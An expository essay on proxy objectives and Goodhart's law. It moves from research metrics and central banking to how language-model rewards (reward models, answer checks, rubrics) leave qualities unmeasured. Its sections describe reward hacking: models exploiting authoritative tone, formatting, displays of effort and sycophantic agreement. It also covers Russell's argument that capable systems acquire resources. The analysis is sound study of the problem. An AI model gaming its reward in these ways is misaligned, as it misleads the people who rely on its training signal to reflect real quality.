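# Proxy Objectives and the Qualities They Leave Unmeasured

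## Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is something measurable that people reward because they cannot easily measure what they want. Governments judge schools by test scores and economies by gross domestic product, and a person who wants to be healthy may count steps. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives the example of a department that wants good research and counts publications. At first, research improves as people publish more. But the staff have limited time, and eventually the easiest way to add a publication is to submit another variation of the same paper. The count then keeps rising while the research gets worse.

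The department's *true goal* is good research, judged by its quantity, significance and originality. The publication count is the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in that earns the reward. Significance and originality are *unmeasured qualities*, features of the true goal that the proxy does not count. The department left them out because they are harder to assess. Anyone can count papers in an afternoon, but judging whether a paper is significant takes an expert, and experts may disagree for years.

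Neth calls the outcome *proxy failure*, meaning that raising the proxy eventually lowers the true goal. The term comes from John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They used it more broadly, for the pressure that makes an imperfect proxy a worse approximation of its goal once rewards or selection depend on it. They stressed that the failure is often only partial. In Neth's stricter sense, a department whose research has merely stopped improving has not yet suffered proxy failure.

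### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The usual name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of the money in circulation) that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (posted online in 2018), the economist Charles Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property crash would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns came in the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets.

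At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart turned the observation into a law: a statistical pattern that economists have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", with a little evidence behind it and no theory. It overlaps with the Lucas critique, the argument that a change of policy changes how people behave, since they now have a reason to meet the target. Goodhart thinks the law is somewhat broader because the authorities react too. They want to be seen to hit the target they announced, so they may adjust their own conduct or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

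Most people know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her paper *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the audit of British universities, and her wording applies beyond central banking and statistical series. It is a claim about the information a measure provides. If every student in a school now passes the exam, the exam no longer separates strong students from weak ones. It has therefore stopped being a good measure, even if all of them have learned more than their predecessors did.

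*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that the psychologist Donald Campbell arguably reached the idea before either of them. Under Campbell's law, the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, if superiors judge a police force by the share of crimes it solves, officers can corrupt the indicator by not recording complaints they don't expect to solve. They can also damage justice itself by arranging a lighter sentence for a burglar who confesses to a string of other burglaries, whether or not he committed them.

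Only that second half is a claim that the activity itself gets worse. Goodhart's regularity can collapse, and Strathern's exam can stop distinguishing between students, while the thing people care about stays the same or even improves. None of the three formulations is enough to determine what happens to a particular unmeasured quality, such as the originality of a department's papers. That requires knowing what the proxy counts and how people, or a training algorithm, raise it.

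### Three kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes proxies by how they differ from the true goal. If the true goal is a function of *n* features, a *subset proxy* is a function of only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The publication count is a subset proxy if the department's goal includes how much research gets done.

A proxy can also measure every quality and still go badly wrong because it combines them with too simple a formula. Suppose the true value of a year's work is α*x* + β*y*, where *x* is the number of papers and *y* their average significance, and nobody knows the weights α and β. The department might just add *x* and *y*. If α is 1 and β is 10, two papers of significance 6 are worth 62 and twelve papers of significance 1 are worth 22. The simple sum scores them 8 and 13, which reverses their order.

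A *correlated proxy* measures something that is not part of the true goal. The department could reward grant income because researchers who win grants have tended to do good work, even if nobody there values the income for its own sake.

Real measures mix these faults, but distinguishing them is useful because they need different repairs. Better weights will fix a formula but not a subset proxy, which needs a way to measure the missing feature. Neth concentrates on subset proxies because people use proxies mainly when they can't measure everything that matters, and discusses a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, maximising a subset proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value.

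### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy and its goal diverge once someone optimises the proxy. *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant's summary for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates all four using height as a proxy for skill at basketball.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise in the measure. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties is probably a worse player than the best player, who is 6'3". In the simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high measured value also selects for a large error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the expected true value is half the measured value, so a candidate who measures 6 has an expected true value of 3. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the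 most fundamental of the effects because every inexact measure produces it.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, disputes that regressional Goodhart deserves Goodhart's name, and the arithmetic gives this view some support. The candidate who measures 6 is still the better choice, though less good than the score suggests. Selection has exposed an existing error without changing the relationship between the measure and the goal. If regressional Goodhart were the only way proxies failed, optimizing a proxy harder would lead to disappointing results but would never cause harm.

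*Extremal* Goodhart can cause harm because a relationship between a proxy and its goal that holds over the ordinary range may fail at the extremes, where optimisation leads. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, such failures occur either because the proxy's designers fitted too simple a curve to too narrow a range of cases or because the world works differently beyond some threshold.

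In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up the sport, but playing doesn't make people taller. A teacher who changes the marks in the register makes the same mistake more directly, since the marks improve but nobody has learned anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, aspiring professionals who know that scouts look for height might lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after the possibly apocryphal story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and thereby encouraged people to breed them. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, later modeled a version of this problem in statistical prediction. In their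 model, people manipulate, at some cost to themselves, the characteristics an algorithm uses to make predictions about them, so an algorithm fitted to unmanipulated data predicts poorly in use.

Omitting a feature is distinct from all four variants. Omission is a property of the proxy, and anyone can identify it by comparing the proxy with the goal before people respond to the incentive. The publication count omitted significance from the day the department adopted it. The four variants describe what happens afterwards, and all of them are compatible with that one omission. A committee that hires the candidate with the longest list will partly be selecting for luck. A count of sixty papers a year may indicate something very different from a count of four. The head of department can raise the total by counting conference abstracts, and staff can raise it by splitting one study into five papers.

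A proxy can also diverge from its goal when it omits nothing. A noisy measure of the complete goal is subject to the regressional effect, and a formula that includes every feature can still mislead an optimiser if its weights are wrong. Some omissions are harmless. If careful work happens to be the quickest way to publish more, rewarding the number of publications will make the work more careful. A list of what a proxy omits therefore shows where damage might occur, but not whether it will.

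### How a language model is trained

A language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing and have the model assign a probability to every possible next word, or fragment of a word, at each point in it. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeat this a vast number of times. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, sensible or not, but it is not yet an assistant that answers questions well.

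The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to raise the average reward. In one common method, used in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. The developers therefore have to convey what they want from this stage largely through one number per answer, which can come from three kinds of source.

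The oldest of the three is a *reward model*, a second model trained to score answers as human raters would. Raters see two answers to a prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then fit the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts the choice, with equal scores meaning even odds and a wide gap meaning near certainty. In the standard version, they also penalise the language model for drifting too far from where it started. A reward model takes in the whole text of an answer, so its design excludes no visible feature. However, it learns whatever swayed the raters. If they had no time to check a claim, its truth could affect their choice only through how true it looked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as examples of features that win approval and that a model can then exploit.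 These are correlated proxies in Neth's sense. Some developers replace the human raters with another AI model, which is cheaper but makes that model's blind spots part of the target.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Plesner and colleagues describe this as the method of choice for training models to reason. Its strength is that no opinion is involved, so a persuasive manner earns nothing. Its weakness is that the usual check depends only on the final result, which makes it a very pure subset proxy. A lucky guess scores as well as a derivation, and a muddled explanation scores as well as a clear one. Wang and colleagues observe that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. Developers can add separate terms for style or length,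 but each is another proxy that somebody has to design.

Medical and legal questions often have no single correct answer, so developers increasingly use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A language model judges whether each criterion is met, and a formula combines the verdicts. In the version that Plesner and colleagues describe, each criterion has a positive or negative weight, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for advising urgent care and 3 for asking about current medication, and subtracts 4 for stating a wrong dose. An answer that advises urgent care but states a wrong dose scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Without the error it would score 0.625.

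A rubric can cover tone, caution or completeness, which no answer key contains. But a feature left off the rubric affects the reward only if it helps satisfy a listed criterion, and a listed feature counts only as far as the judge can detect it. *RubricArmor* (2026) simplifies further by giving every criterion the same weight, so the reward is the fraction of criteria passed. This is Neth's unweighted sum, applied to a subset of the features. Criteria can also reward the appearance of a quality. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), rubric scores give credit for visible effort, such as self-correction and rechecking, and a model can learn to produce more of this without improving its answers.

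Wang and colleagues describe all these rewards as compressions, in which many different answers get the same score. When two answers differ only in an unmeasured quality, the reward doesn't favour either one. Training can still change that quality, because answers rarely differ in only one respect, and the quality may accompany or interfere with something that does earn reward.

Three qualities of good thinking and conversation are especially easy to leave out of a proxy. *Calibrated uncertainty* means that a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the claims they make with 80% confidence turn out true. *Receptivity* is readiness to take in what another person says and to change one's view when the reasons warrant it. *Depth* is how far an account explains why something is so, regardless of its length or difficulty. A final answer can be correct without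 any of these qualities. What happens to them when training rewards something else? Can anyone measure them well enough to make them targets, or would each measure be another flawed proxy, like a publication count?

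## When an unrewarded quality falls, stays or rises

*Optimisation pressure* on a quality here means the change in its average level caused by selecting for the proxy. This pressure can be positive, zero or negative even when the quality is missing from the reward. People often say that such a quality is under "no optimisation pressure", which suggests that training will leave it alone or let it decay. Either guess can be wrong, and a short calculation shows when.

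### The drift penalty

According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), penalising drift from the starting model is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, which should be smallest on answers like those it was trained on.

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives an answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*) and the trained model gives it π(*y*), the divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical. A model that starts with four equally likely answers and ends up always giving the same one has drifted by log 4, or about 1.39 *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Training then tries to maximise

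average reward − (1/*b*) × divergence,

where *b* sets how strongly training selects for reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known exact solution. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*b* × reward) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

π(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*b* *r*(*y*)) / *Z*(*b*), where *Z*(*b*) = Σ *p*(*y*) exp(*b* *r*(*y*)).

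The proof is to solve this formula for the reward *r*(*y*) and substitute the result into the objective. For any candidate model, the objective then equals a constant minus 1/*b* times the candidate's divergence from the reweighted model. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are the same, so no candidate can score higher on the objective than the reweighted model.

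Setting *b* = 0 gives back the starting model. As *b* grows, the solution approaches pure reward maximisation, but only among answers the starting model could already produce, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out. Nobody can sample from this ideal model directly, because computing *Z*(*b*) means summing over every possible text, but practical methods can get close. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues describe a method that draws a random number of answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal model's at the same average reward.

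### Pressure as a covariance

Now take any quality *q*(*y*), whether or not the reward counts it. Its average under the reweighted model is *A*(*b*) = *N*(*b*)/*Z*(*b*), where *N*(*b*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *q*(*y*) exp(*b* *r*(*y*)). Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of *r*(*y*). So *N*′/*Z* is the average of *q* × *r* under the reweighted model, and *Z*′/*Z* is the average of *r*. The quotient rule then gives

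*A*′(*b*) = *N*′/*Z* − (*N*/*Z*)(*Z*′/*Z*) = average(*q* × *r*) − average(*q*) × average(*r*).

The right-hand side is the covariance of quality and reward among the answers that the model currently gives, so the average of any quality changes with *b* at a rate equal to this covariance. The covariance is positive when answers of above-average quality tend to earn above-average reward, and negative when they tend to earn below-average reward. If the quality is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the average reward never falls as selection strengthens.

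Under Price's equation, which George Price derived while studying natural selection, selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. Shapira and colleagues prove a version for language models that replaces fitness with exp(*b* × reward). The total change in a quality, from no selection up to strength *b*, is its covariance with exp(*b* × reward) in the starting model, divided by *Z*(*b*).

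In Price's equation, the covariance describes the effect of selection, and a second term accounts for offspring that differ from their parents. The ideal solution has no second term, because reweighting an answer doesn't alter its text. Real training can have something like it, because all of a model's answers depend on the same parameters, and making one answer more probable may also change the answers to unrelated prompts.

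### One reward, three outcomes

Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt with equal probability, and write each as (reward, quality): (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The average quality starts at 0.75. Its covariance with the reward is 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125, so quality begins to fall. At strength *b* the average is (e^*b* + 2)/(2e^*b* + 2), which is about 0.63 at *b* = 1 and tends to 0.5 as *b* grows. Quality falls because the answers that earn the reward happen to have less of it on average, even though nothing in the reward penalises it.

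If the third answer is changed to (0, 0), the covariance is zero and average quality stays at 0.5 however strong the selection is. If the fourth answer is also changed to (0, 0), average quality starts at 0.25, reaches about 0.37 at *b* = 1 and tends to 0.5 as *b* increases, even though quality is not part of the reward.

The rewarded answers are the same in all three cases, so quality ends at the same level, the average for those answers. The cases differ only in the answers that training discards. Leaving a quality out of the reward therefore doesn't determine whether it falls, stays or rises. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", meaning compressed rewards. All three cases have such a reward, but quality falls in only one.

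When the reward can only be 0 or 1, as in a check of a final answer, the average level of an unrewarded quality on a given prompt never changes direction. Reweighting shifts probability from incorrect answers to correct ones but doesn't change the average quality within each group. A developer who wants to know whether rewarding correct answers will make explanations clearer could therefore sample some answers before training and compare the clarity of the correct and incorrect ones. This requires a way to judge clarity, but only for the sample.

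The size of the effect also depends on how much the quality varies. For a quality that an answer either has or lacks, the initial rate of change is the share of answers with it, times the share without it, times the difference in average reward between the two groups. If half the answers have the quality, the product of the shares is 0.25. If only 1% have it, the product is about 0.01, and the same difference in reward changes the share of answers with the quality about 25 times more slowly at first.

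Shapira and colleagues tested whether sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief, changes in the predicted direction. For each of a set of factual questions that included such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. As *n* grew, the same reward model made agreement more common on the prompts where it had received more reward and less common on the others. A quality's average over all prompts can therefore stay the same while the quality rises on some prompts and falls on others.

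### Why the direction can reverse

The covariance between quality and reward depends on which answers the model currently gives, and selection changes those answers. When selection is weak, the many ordinary answers largely determine the covariance. As selection gets stronger, it depends more on the few answers with the highest rewards, and quality and reward may be related quite differently among them.

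Suppose that out of 100 equally likely answers, 49 are poor, with reward 0 and quality 0, and 50 are good, with reward 1 and quality 1. The last one exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets reward 3, but has quality 0.

| Strength *b* | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 0.11 |

At first, selection mostly replaces poor answers with good ones. Quality peaks near *b* = 1.07, after which selection mostly replaces good answers with the trick. If quality is the true goal, this is proxy failure in Neth's strict sense. It is also extremal Goodhart, since the reward tracks quality perfectly for 99 of the 100 answers.

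A quality that initially has zero covariance with reward can still change on average as selection strengthens. Suppose three equally likely answers have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and qualities 1, 0 and 1. The covariance is zero at the start, yet average quality rises from 0.67 to about 0.76 at *b* = 1, and tends to 1 as *b* grows. Selection leaves a quality's average unchanged at every strength only if that average is the same at each level of reward.

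Khalaf and colleagues list four possible paths for the true reward as selection strengthens: a steady gain, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady loss. They present a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once. The theorem does not hold if the true reward can depend on the proxy in any way. If we add to the 100 answers above an excellent one, with reward 6, quality 1 and a starting probability of one in ten million, average quality rises to about 0.66, falls to 0.17 at *b* = 3 and climbs back to 0.62 at *b* = 4.

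### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known measurements of a rise and fall. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

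The gold score rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted one curve for each method of optimisation:

- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α is the rate of early gains and β is how sharply the curve bends down. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β with a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles the peak's height and its distance from the start. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, a divergence of about 10 nats.

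Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

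The KL penalty did not help much in these experiments. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* to achieve the same gain, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

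"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in true score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a reward model becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. Regressional Goodhart in its simplest form, with normally distributed noise, would have reduced the gains without causing a fall.

A fall in the gold score does not show which unmeasured qualities fell, because the score is a single overall verdict and some qualities may have risen while others fell. The gold score is also only a partial substitute for human judgement, since an experiment that treats the rater's verdict as the truth cannot detect the rater's mistakes.

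*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. A plain quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the results are better evidence for the rise and fall than for that exact formula.

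Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. They selected answers by best-of-*n*, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and by the exponential reweighting described above. With either method, the peak gain grew roughly as the square root of log *M*. This fitted much better than growth proportional to *M* or to the square root of *M*, though for the smallest proxy log *M* fitted just as well. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

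If the peak grows this way, more data brings diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The theory behind the formula treats training as a search for the best of many normally distributed answers. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. In this model the true reward levels off when the data run out but does not fall, because each answer's proxy score equals its expected true reward given the data. The true reward can therefore fall only if the proxy overrates some of the answers it ranks highest.

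Aouad and colleagues also prove that if the true rewards of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a model that has drifted by *K* nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2*K*). The same proof limits both gains and losses in any quality with such a distribution. A drift of half a nat can move the quality's average by at most one standard deviation, and a drift of 8 nats by at most four. The drift penalty therefore gives such qualities some protection even though nobody measures them.

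Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't find the peak before they reach it, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates the best stopping point from a sample of answers scored on both the proxy and the true reward. The two positions are compatible. A peak is predictable when somebody can measure the true goal on a sample, as Gao and colleagues could, but Maier and colleagues have in mind cases where nobody can describe the gap between the proxy and the goal. An unmeasured quality may belong to either group, depending on whether judging it just takes a lot of work or nobody knows how to do it.

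### Errors with heavy tails

How far the true goal can rise also depends on how often a proxy makes enormous errors. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* analyses a simple model in which the measured score is *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is an independent error. Selection keeps only outcomes that score above a threshold, and the post examines what happens to their average *V* as the threshold rises without limit.

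The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value *x* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Wealth is one example. Normal distributions have light tails, so a very high total most likely comes from a fairly high *V* and a fairly high *X*. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from one very large component and an ordinary one. If the error has the heavier tail by a wide enough margin, the very large component is almost always the error. The average of *V* may rise at first, but in the limit it returns to its starting value. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and *V* has no upper bound, the average of *V* grows without limit.

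In the heavy-tailed case, which the post calls "catastrophic", selection does not improve the true goal, *V*, but does not make it worse either. With independent errors, selection cannot lower the average of *V*, because an outcome with a high *V* is at least as likely to pass the threshold as one with a low *V*.

Kwa and colleagues show that a drift penalty does not solve the problem. Suppose a trained model behaves exactly like the starting model except that, with probability *c*/*t*, it gives an answer that scores about *t*. These rare answers add about *c* to the average reward. If the chance of a score above *t* was originally 1/*t*², then with *c* = 10 and *t* = 1,000,000 the average reward rises by 10 while the model drifts by less than 0.0002 nats. Only one answer in 100,000 has changed, so performance on the true goal and nearly every other quality stays the same. With light tails,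 extreme answers are so improbable under the starting model that making them this common causes too much drift. The trick cannot work if the reward has an upper limit, such as a pass mark or a fraction of criteria met.

They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random token strings. They also searched automatically for strings that the larger model would overrate. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have produced about 13 nats of divergence but raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The test measures total scores, not errors, but heavy-tailed errors would normally show up in the total.

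The assumption of independence looks much weaker. Kwa and colleagues concede that it "seems to be violated in practice", and Gao's curves are also evidence against it. If reward models' errors are roughly normal and independent of true quality, the true reward should keep rising, but the gold score fell. The most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the kind of answer. But these were different reward models, so this inference is only suggestive.

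Without independence, the outcome can be worse than no selection at all, even if the evaluator is right on average about both good and bad answers. Suppose half of all plans are good, with true value 1, and the evaluator always scores them correctly. The other half are bad, with true value −1, and are so confusing that the evaluator scores them 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. Good plans then score 1, and bad plans score 9 or −11. If only plans that score above 5 are accepted, they will all be bad, and the average true value falls from 0 to −1. Dependence can also help. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of formal proofs, where excellent work may be easier to check than mediocre work.

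### A geometric account

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rise and fall without assuming any random error in the proxy. They consider an agent that chooses actions in a finite set of situations. They describe its behaviour by a list of numbers, one for each pair of situation and action. Each number measures how often the agent takes that action in that situation, with later actions given less weight. The lists that the agent's possible behaviours can produce form a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or a cube. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and moving further in that direction earns more reward.

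Training on the proxy roughly follows the steepest route uphill. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, every step through the interior of the shape raises both rewards. Eventually the route reaches a side and has to turn along it, in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's, in which case the true reward falls.

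For example, suppose the proxy is 2*x* + *y* and the true reward is *x* + 2*y*, so their directions of steepest increase are about 37° apart. Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative, and their sum can't exceed 3. Following the proxy's steepest increase from (0.5, 0.25) to the boundary at (2, 1) raises the true reward from 1 to 4. From there, the proxy can rise only if *x* increases and *y* decreases, so the route follows the boundary to the corner at (3, 0). This raises the proxy from 5 to 6 but lowers the true reward from 4 to 3.

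If the slanted limit is replaced with two separate ones, *x* ≤ 2 and *y* ≤ 3, the route still reaches (2, 1) but then turns straight up to (2, 3), and the true reward rises from 4 to 8. The proxy and true reward functions are the same in both versions, and only the limits on behaviour differ. The slanted limit does harm because, along it, *x* can rise only if *y* falls.

This account is closely related to the covariance. If one treats quality and reward as two lists of numbers, measured from their averages and weighted by the model's current probabilities, their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. The covariance becomes negative exactly when that angle passes 90°. Under exponential reweighting, the route curves gradually instead of turning at a wall.

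Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the true reward falls. They built thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations, drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and blended the two in varying proportions to make proxies. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments, and less often when the proxy was closer to it. That figure comes from random rewards in small environments, so it is not an estimate for language models. But it does show that an imperfect proxy can often be fully optimised without the true reward ever falling.

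## Why optimising some features drives the others down

Karwowski's random environments suggest that harm from an imperfect proxy is far from certain, but many people in AI safety expect it by default. They often quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He warned that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Russell compared this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and could then no longer eat.

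A footnote to *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further and describes extreme values as certain when the objective is linear and the options form a convex region with flat sides. It cites the fundamental theorem of linear programming, which guarantees that at least one corner of the region is optimal, provided an optimum exists. But the omitted variable need not be at an extreme in that corner. In the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 1), the largest *x* is at (3, 1), where *y* is in the middle of its range. And if *x* and *y* can each take any value between 0 and 1 independently, *y* can have any value when *x* is largest. Russell's conclusion therefore needs an assumption about how the variables limit one another.

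### One budget for every feature

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which a shared constraint limits the features a person cares about. A state of the world is a list *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_*L*) of *L* such features. True utility *U*(*s*) is continuous and strictly increasing in each feature, so more of any feature is better if the others stay the same. Each feature *i* has a lower bound *b*_*i*. A state is feasible if every feature is at or above its bound and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and strictly increasing in each feature. *C* can be thought of as the resources a state uses minus the resources available.

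The proxy is a subset proxy, continuous and strictly increasing in each feature it counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the optimiser moves through feasible states, by any route, and eventually brings the proxy as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is at 5. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. If the proxy adds these two, its optimum has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, which gives a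 true utility of about 14.1. In the simulation, the site started with high diversity and well-being. True utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting level. It ended below that level whichever two features were in the proxy.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 explains the two zeros. If the optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lower bound in that state.

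The proof is by contradiction. Call the final state *s*\*, and suppose that some omitted feature *k* is above its minimum, so that *s*\*_*k* > *b*_*k*. Lower it by a small amount ε that keeps it above *b*_*k*. The proxy doesn't depend on *k*, so its value stays the same. But *C* is strictly increasing, so the new state uses fewer resources:

*C*(*s*\* − ε**e**_*k*) < *C*(*s*\*) ≤ 0,

where **e**_*k* is the list with 1 in position *k* and 0 everywhere else. Because *C* is continuous, a small enough increase δ in some counted feature *j* will fit into the space this leaves:

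*C*(*s*\* − ε**e**_*k* + δ**e**_*j*) ≤ 0.

This state is feasible, and the proxy is higher because *j* has risen. So *s*\* was not the proxy's optimum after all.

Neth gives a numerical example with two non-negative features, *x* and *y*. The constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the proxy is *x*. At (4, 2), the constraint is at its limit, since 16 + 4 = 20. Lowering *y* to 1 frees 2 units, enough to raise *x* to about 4.17. Lowering *y* further allows *x* to keep rising until *y* reaches zero.

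This effect depends on the assumption that all the features compete for one resource, so that any cut to an omitted feature, however small, frees some of that resource for a counted one. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017) reproduces a passage that gives a reason to expect such competition from very capable systems. Russell argues there that these systems will acquire physical and computational resources whatever their assigned task.

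True utility doesn't appear in the proof. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers correlated proxies, such as a research department's grant income. If research and grant applications compete for the same staff time, then at the proxy's optimum the staff do as little research as possible and spend the rest of their time on applications. Good research and grant income may have been correlated for decades before anyone rewarded the income, and this kind of competition is one reason such a correlation can disappear.

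The proof also needs a proxy that can always go higher. If the proxy in Neth's example stopped counting at *x* = 3, the state (3, 3) would already have the top score, and cutting *y* would gain nothing. The blog post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers whether targets of this kind are safe. Suppose an AI's reward is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets it makes. It seems to have no reason to do anything drastic, because ordinary methods can produce 15 widgets. But when output is uncertain, the expected reward is

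−variance of *v* − (average of *v* − 15)².

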